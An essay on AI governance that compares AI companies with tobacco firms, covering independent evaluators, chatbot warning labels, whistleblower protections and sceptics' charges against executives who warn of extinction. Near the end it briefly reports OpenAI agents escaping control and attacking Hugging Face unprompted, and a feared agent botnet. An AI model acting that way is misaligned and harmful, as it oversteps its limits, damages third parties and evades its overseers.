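*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. However, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which suggests that it won't approve whatever the company writes. It is harder to know whether METR would contradict Anthropic when more was at stake.

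Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank cannot make them leave. But most of their findings stay secret, whereas METR publishes its conclusions. How to fund independent evaluation is also unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building it up. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to report that a popular model is dangerous.

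The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Casper and colleagues proposed a narrower solution, in which officials automatically receive the unredacted version. Anthropic could then keep its methods from competitors while letting officials responsible for public safety see them.

### Warning labels

Disclosure to users usually takes the form of a warning, and cigarettes provide the longest record of how well warnings work. From 1966, American packets carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Small printed warnings are easy to miss. In a 1989 study, Paul Fischer and colleagues tracked teenagers' eyes while they looked at tobacco adverts, and found that in 44% of cases they never looked at the warning.

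Larger warnings with pictures work better than ordinary text warnings. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) put warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks, randomly assigning each smoker either pictures of smoking's effects or ordinary text. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. That is about one extra person in fifty, a worthwhile gain for such a cheap measure. The trial was too short to show how many stayed off cigarettes.

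Most of the notices the law requires from chatbots are meant to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues, that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243 requires reminders for minors, and it also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The EU requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

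These notices help people who mistake a chatbot for a human, but they do less for people who know it is a machine and become attached to it anyway. The New York Times reported that when Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, a message above every chat already reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Cigarette warnings also name the disease, while a notice that a chatbot is not human doesn't mention dependence or suicide. Researchers would need stronger evidence of those risks before a label could state them as plainly as cigarette packets warn of cancer.

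A warning can also protect the seller from lawsuits. Congress required the first cigarette labels in a 1965 law that also stopped states from requiring their own. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a 1969 version of the law blocked smokers' claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue for fraud. Rose Cipollone had started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer. A jury decided that Liggett should have warned her before 1966 but that she was 80% responsible, so her failure-to-warn claim brought no damages.

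An AI company could use a notice in the same way, by arguing that a user who had read it accepted the risk. Legislators can prevent this by stating that a required notice is a minimum and does not block lawsuits. In design-defect cases, many courts also will not let a maker rely on a warning if it could reasonably have made the product safer. In those courts, a company that could reasonably have made its chatbot less flattering would not escape liability by telling users that it flatters them.

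## Whistleblowers and the right to warn

Disclosure laws work only if somebody can tell when a company breaks them, and often nobody outside the company can. Secrets of tobacco and social media companies became public partly because three insiders broke confidentiality agreements. Employees of AI companies have been speaking out since 2024 but have revealed fewer secrets.

### Williams, Wigand and Haugen

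Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The firm hired him in 1988 to sort the company's internal papers. He smuggled out copies of about 4,000 pages, including a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive. In 1993 he demanded compensation for his heart disease, and a Kentucky court ordered him to return the papers and stop discussing them.

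The next year Williams gave the papers to a lawyer who was helping Mississippi prepare the first state lawsuit against the industry. The same papers also reached Stanton Glantz at the University of California. Brown & Williamson sued the university to get them back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995. The company called Williams a thief, and he did have something to gain, but readers didn't have to trust him because they could read the papers.

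Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until it fired him in 1993, made allegations that depended heavily on his own word. He said that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine, that its lawyers had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that it had kept coumarin, which causes tumours in rodents, in a pipe tobacco after he objected. The company had already stopped his severance pay and health cover, which he needed for a daughter with spina bifida, until he signed a stricter confidentiality agreement. When he talked to CBS and testified for Mississippi in 1995, it sued him. Its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life, but the Wall Street Journal found little support for the most serious accusations in it. CBS held back his interview for months because its lawyers feared a huge lawsuit for inducing him to break his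 agreement.

Brown & Williamson dropped its case against Wigand in 1997, as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states. By then he was teaching in a high school for a fraction of his old salary. Because of Wigand and Williams, the states' lawyers had much stronger evidence, but neither can take sole credit for the settlements, since dozens of states were suing.

Frances Haugen had better legal protection. Before leaving Facebook in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages, including the research on teenagers. Her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud to the SEC, but not people who give documents to a newspaper, which she also did. Facebook did not sue her. Within weeks, it suspended its plan for a children's version of Instagram. A group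 of state attorneys general opened the investigation that led to their 2023 lawsuits and eventually to Meta's $17 billion settlement. Facebook also restricted which employees could read some internal discussions of safety, which probably made another leak harder.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Willison (2024) quotes Vox's estimate that these shares were likely to be worth millions of dollars. This closely resembles Wigand's case, in which Brown & Williamson also used money it owed a former employee to buy his silence.

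OpenAI's agreement had an exception that let signers bring claims before government agencies if the law did not allow them to give up that right. But an engineer with millions of dollars at stake would have needed a lawyer to tell her which claims qualified, and the exception did not cover warnings to the public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, left in April 2024 without signing, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After Vox's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" (reproduced in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published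 company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so he may have been telling the truth, but he was responsible for the policy either way. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise it.

### The right-to-warn letter

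On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, did not give their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

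1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees have earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

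The fourth demand went furthest, because it would have let employees decide that the other channels had failed. The letter limited this by saying that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that companies need not meet the fourth demand once they had an adequate anonymous process. OpenAI, which had by then accepted most of the first demand, replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important.

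Kokotajlo also told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but it is one of the few AI cases in which a named insider revealed a hidden fact, the company denied it, and the insider turned out to be right.

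### Departures and dismissals since 2025

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation either, so we can conclude little about OpenAI from the case, but it is good evidence that employees need somewhere independent to take a dispute.

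Private contracts can make it harder for former employees to speak out. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir, because her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. She still testified to the Senate the next month. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* cites a Washington Post report that people who exposed Meta's conduct faced years of unemployment and financial hardship.

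Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. On September 8, 2026, the researcher, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, quote him. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. (He still had shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.)

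Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. As Lau and colleagues summarize it, this report is closer to the tobacco cases than Coxon's post is, because it concerns particular warnings that executives received and outsiders did not know about. The report came out while OpenAI was still dealing with the escapes of its own agents.

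### A skipped safety test

The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. Separate laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A federal civil servant who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety is protected even if nobody broke the law, but an engineer at OpenAI who reports the same danger generally is not.

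Suppose an engineer works on the software that runs a company's models. The company has promised in its published safety framework to test, before each release, whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. She looks through the records for a model that is about to launch and finds no sign of the test. She asks her manager, who tells her to drop it.

California's general whistleblower law bars the company from punishing her for reporting what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. But before 2026, skipping the test would normally have broken only a voluntary promise. Her lawyer could argue that the company had deceived its customers or investors about its testing, and might win, but she would have to risk her job before knowing whether the law protected her.

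The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, improves her position by requiring developers above set computing and revenue thresholds to comply with their own published frameworks. Skipping the promised test is now a breach of the law, and any employee may report it to the state attorney general. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the test was skipped, so she stays protected even if the test records are later found in another folder.

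If the framework had never mentioned that test, SB 53 would protect her only if she were a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would also have to reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold. It is unclear whether an engineer who maintains the software counts as a covered employee. SB 53 probably does not protect contractors, and it does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

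The engineer can report a breach of the framework before the model has hurt anyone, so San Francisco Public Press was too harsh in reporting that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The paper correctly reported that legislators greatly narrowed the protections in September 2025. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and all employees.

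The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at companies of any size. They could report a breach of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI. They could go to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress or a manager, but the bill does not list journalists.

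Sayidali and colleagues call this the strongest of the proposals, and for most dangers it is. SB 53 may protect the engineer better, though. Without the test, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and the company could argue that an unknown danger is not a "specific" one. It could also argue that breaking its framework violates California law, not federal law. Her claim would be stronger if an earlier version of the model had done badly on the same test. The two laws would therefore work best together, and a federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave her worse off even if it contained the Senate's protections.

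In Europe, she would rely on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, so skipping an important test could well be a breach. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 leaves out relatives, because both partners in San Francisco area couples often work in AI.

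Under the directive, the engineer could also speak to a journalist if she had reported the matter to the authorities and they had not acted in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believed that the public faced an imminent danger. This resembles the fourth demand in the right-to-warn letter. However, the directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so it has a gap similar to the American one. An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to the EU's AI Office, but if she were fired for it, a European court probably couldn't reinstate her.

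| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected breaches of any law | In force |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's labour law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
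| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, unaddressed dangers and security weaknesses | Not law; lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

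Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with four co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month the two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, also had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

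### What a whistleblower can still lose

SB 53 makes a retaliation case easier for an employee to win. She has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The OpenAI executive fired in January would have benefited from this rule only if her complaints qualified, and general concerns about children's safety don't count as reports of catastrophic risk. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so an employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat.

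Under the Senate bill, a whistleblower who won would get her job back with double back pay. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $600,000. If she also had $2 million in vested shares and the company stopped her from selling them, a court would have to decide whether the bill covered that loss. Staff at private AI companies often can sell shares only in sales that the company arranges, so a company can hurt them by shutting them out of a sale, without taking any shares away. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill saying that taking back equity is retaliation.

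Another proposal would forbid companies from writing agreements that silence people, instead of only making such agreements unenforceable. An engineer who doesn't know that her agreement is void will obey it. The SEC already has such a rule for securities cases, and one of the companies it penalised in the 2024 fiscal year paid $18 million. A third proposal would protect unpaid outside researchers, who test models for dangerous behaviour and can lose their access if they find something embarrassing. Companies need to be able to cut off researchers who abuse that access, so a law would have to distinguish abuse from an unwelcome result.

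### Secrets, leaks and false alarms

AI companies' main objection to broad protection is that employees might expose trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might misuse the law against companies. He said his group took the companies' worry seriously and was looking for a balance.

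The worry is reasonable for publication but weaker for reports to officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and a 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets confidentially to the government to report a suspected violation of the law. Excluding contractors does little to protect secrets, since they often see the same files as employees. The companies could ask for strict confidentiality instead, which would also benefit whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 for not requiring the attorney general's office to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

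Security leaks are more serious. An employee who revealed how to get around a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and a stolen copy of the model could never be recovered. The Senate bill protects reports to any of the 535 members of Congress, few of whom could handle such material safely. A secure office with technical staff would be a better place to send these reports, and legislators could require companies to tell employees how to reach it. But security failures are also among the things employees most need to report. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board that its defences against foreign spies were inadequate. The company said it had fired him for sharing internal information. He said the document he shared contained nothing sensitive and that his warning was part of the reason he was fired.

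Some whistleblowers will be wrong. AI researchers disagree widely about what their models might do, and a false alarm could delay a useful product or damage a colleague's reputation. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes the wildest claims while allowing honest mistakes. SB 53 also gives covered employees at large developers an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation, so the company can often correct a mistake before anyone outside hears of it. Employees may use this channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause. Someone whose fear was sincere but poorly founded could lose her job if the company worked out who she was.

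### Hidden facts and open disagreements

Wigand accused Brown & Williamson of things it denied doing. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His main claim, that people building AI think it could kill everyone, was something Anthropic's chief executive had been saying for years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A cigarette maker's head of research could not have expected to keep his job after making a similar admission in 1954.

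Disagreements like Coxon's are still worth hearing. He had seen the models at work, and he gave up a good deal of money to say what he thought. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or people who have left. If so, most insiders' fears probably rest on public arguments rather than secret discoveries.

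Departing employees may also speak in generalities because confidentiality agreements still cover most of what they know. A researcher who saw her former employer skip a test may be free to say only that the company is reckless. Coxon's account rules out this explanation in his case, but it may apply to others. The Microsoft test in India and the warnings that OpenAI executives dismissed show that AI companies have secrets of this kind. The best-documented ones so far concern broken procedures and ignored warnings. No AI whistleblower has produced a study showing that a company knew its product was killing people and denied it.

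Whistleblower laws are best suited to the procedural secrets. An official who receives the engineer's report can ask for the test results and check whether she is right. The official could do little with Coxon's post, because it describes no incident to investigate. Someone in Coxon's position mainly needs to be able to criticise a former employer without losing money already earned, which was the first demand in the 2024 letter.

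## When sceptics turn the comparison on executives who warn of catastrophe

Cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product killed people, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies openly say that theirs might. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some sceptics believe that such warnings benefit AI companies, as denial benefited the cigarette makers.

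The sceptics make four accusations, and a person can accept one and reject the others. They say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, advertise the product, and lead to rules that favour the largest companies. They also accuse the executives of hypocrisy, saying they would stop building AI if they believed the warnings. This last accusation fits poorly with the others because it is strongest if the executives are sincere.

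### Distraction

Nicolas Kayser-Bril draws the contrast with tobacco most directly, in an article for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Cigarette makers responded to unwelcome findings by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril writes that AI executives instead talk about disasters that have not happened, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

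Geoff Mulgan, a former head of the British prime minister's Strategy Unit, suggests a motive in *The AI distraction playbook* (2026). To raise money, AI executives have to describe their technology as world-changing, but if it is, voters may ask why private companies should be in charge of it. Mulgan lists seven tactics that he thinks have kept governments from acting on that question. One, "Amplify", is to issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, which divert journalists' and politicians' attention from facial recognition, bias and copyright. Another, "Feint", is to call for regulation publicly while lobbying against it privately.

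Mulgan traces the statements to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and others backed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. The letter asked for research, and Musk gave $10 million for that research the same month. Mulgan is right that no regulation followed, but his claim that nobody acted on the letter overlooks this donation.

Proving that distraction was a strategy would require a document in which an AI executive recommends talking about extinction to deflect pressure, comparable to Brown & Williamson's doubt memo. Nobody has published one. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. He relies mostly on the order of events, some of which he gets wrong.

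| Claim in AlgorithmWatch's article | What happened |
|---|---|
| Executives including Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023, and none of them observed it | The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's nonprofit, organised the letter. Musk signed it and had registered his own AI company that month. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. |
| The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement in May 2023 | A nonprofit published it. They signed it, as did many academics. |
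| US government documents, for example from 2016, never listed societal collapse as a risk | A White House report of October 2016 described machines escaping control and humans dying out, but advised that such fears should have little effect on current policy. |
| In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules | She did, but she also wanted companies to follow the principles of the EU's AI Act before it took effect. |
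| A few months later she pushed to water down the Act | Negotiators agreed on the Act that December and included extra duties for the most capable models. The Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of it in November 2025. |

The European case fits the accusation badly. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy led the push to spare general-purpose models from binding rules. The French AI company Mistral, whose chief executive is sceptical of fears about extinction, had lobbied for this. OpenAI had lobbied too. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This supports what Mulgan says about feints, since by mid-2023 Altman was asking Congress for licences. But OpenAI sought lighter rules in Europe by describing its model as safe.

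In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators might still respond differently from survey participants, because committees have limited time for hearings. Even so, state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety in 2026.

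### Advertising

Sceptics argue that a frightening essay by an AI executive advertises the product, since a machine that could wipe out humanity could presumably also do routine office work such as handling invoices. Quartz read one of Amodei's earlier essays partly as a "positioning statement", and counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant the phrase as a warning, but it also describes something a customer might well want to buy.

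A message in which marketing staff planned a warning to help a product launch would be good evidence for this accusation. The closest case is GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and the decision brought the model far more attention than a normal release would have. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But a company that was honestly unsure about the risk would also have withheld the model at first and released it later.

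Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a reputation for caution is useful. He writes that many of the people Anthropic hired chose it because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes do the same. He asks those employees to tell the companies they turned down, so that they will copy the practice. Anthropic therefore benefits commercially from its concern about safety. But the benefit comes from looking careful, which a company can do without warning people that its product might kill them.

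Jacob Coxon rejected the accusation when he resigned from Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press in order to sound sensible. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe, which would be odd if the warnings were meant as advertising.

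### Rules that favour the largest companies

Suppose a law requires an independent audit that costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. Warnings of catastrophe make an expensive law easier to justify, so a large company could profit from them even if it hated the audits.

Matt Stoller, a critic of monopolies, writes in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that AI executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, because they are competing hard with each other and with cheaper Chinese models. He grants that AI is getting more capable and that some dangerous events have happened, but his main concern is that the people who profit from AI are deciding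 how governments should control it. In Reason, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian case that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent.

The proposals are better evidence than the timing of the warnings. Altman asked Congress in 2023 for a licensing agency, and told senators that OpenAI could bear burdens a smaller company couldn't. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls, which keep advanced chips from Chinese competitors. But Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, and the start-up in the example would be too small for that law's main duties. And OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that has campaigned against a legislator who sponsored a state safety law, which he would have little reason to do if such laws benefited OpenAI.

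One tobacco company, Philip Morris, did ask for regulation. It supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, while its main competitors opposed it. They complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's Marlboro, already the leading brand. Their complaint was reasonable, but the law also banned most flavoured cigarettes and made companies disclose their ingredients. A rule can suit the largest company and still protect the public, so legislators need to examine the rule as well as the proposer's motives.

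### Hypocrisy

In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport called these warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, which he wrote in response to an Anthropic report on AI that builds better AI. He asked readers to imagine Ford warning in a slick report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers existed.

Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop immediately and do all they can to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explaining what their tools are good for and promising not to cause a catastrophe.

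This leaves out an executive who believes that the danger is real and that his company reduces it. The Ford comparison doesn't fit this executive, because Ford can prevent fires in its trucks by not making them. If any company's AI could kill everyone, Anthropic would not make its customers safe by closing. A better comparison would be a carmaker who thinks that any manufacturer's truck might burn down the city. He would still need to give people a very good reason for making trucks.

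Public Citizen's accusation is narrower and harder to answer. In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of Public Citizen told Common Dreams that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action also justifies binding rules for the companies creating it. He suspected the plan would mainly enrich Silicon Valley, and some signatories do sell what they asked governments to provide.

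A company can answer Branch by supporting binding rules rather than shutting down. Its lobbying records would show whether it has supported them, and by that measure Anthropic does better than OpenAI.

### Alexander's replies

In October 2026, Alexander called the first three accusations "clearly false". He pointed out that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. A 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

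He also cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. In this small group, a financial interest in AI goes with less worry about it, the opposite of the pattern the sceptics describe.

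The survey is good evidence against a corporate plot, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted for its 2023 survey replied, and the share who put the risk at 10% or more varied from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Academics who build AI may well share some of the industry's assumptions. But Ball's objection implies only that they are mistaken, and a plot would require them to be lying.

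Concern has probably grown since then. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

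Alexander also argues that the executives were giving these warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, according to a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

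This is strong evidence that the executives did not invent the danger to sell chatbots. Alexander acknowledges that they became much louder in 2026, which this evidence doesn't explain. The models' new abilities are one explanation, and the coming share sales are another.

Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Kayser-Bril's remark about nuclear power supports this, since reactor makers presumably understood that frightened customers do not buy reactors. So does the public reaction in September 2026. Attention to AI rose more in one week than it had in the past year, according to polling by Blue Rose Research, and many legislators called for regulation. A company that wanted to keep regulators away would have been foolish to provoke that reaction. But a warning that hurts the industry can still help the one company known for being careful.

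Alexander's replies therefore work well against the idea that the executives are lying, but less well against the idea that they benefit. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the difference in 1983 with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers did because the bans removed legal competitors. Amodei could likewise believe his warnings and still profit if they led to laws that held back his competitors.

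The replies don't answer the accusation of hypocrisy, and they somewhat strengthen it. If Amodei has worried about superintelligence since 2013, he has had more than a decade to decide against building it.

### Who promotes the idea of a plot

Some companies also support the claim that safety warnings are a corporate trick. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included criticising METR and calling effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, a "doomer cult". Each line of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the posts came from accounts linked to Andreessen Horowitz, political groups that oppose AI regulation, and the White House. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

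If investors paid people to make growing evidence of danger look invented, they would be manufacturing doubt as the tobacco industry did. Johnston shows who posted and when, and some of them plainly have money at stake, but he does not show that anyone gave them instructions. Because he searched for accounts that were pushing the story, his figures can't be used to estimate what share of all scepticism comes from the industry. He also found several prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, and he grants that groups warning about AI are well funded too and deserve the same suspicion.

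In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman turns the comparison back on the sceptics. He argues that AI denial is now a problem of the left, much as climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could turn the whole internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

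His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

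Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

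In his 2023 parody of ExxonMobil, Alexander asked how anyone would know when to stop promising caution and start practising it. Amodei has now at least named a time. It came after three years in which his company grew from a small competitor into one of the leaders, so a sceptic can reasonably find the timing convenient.

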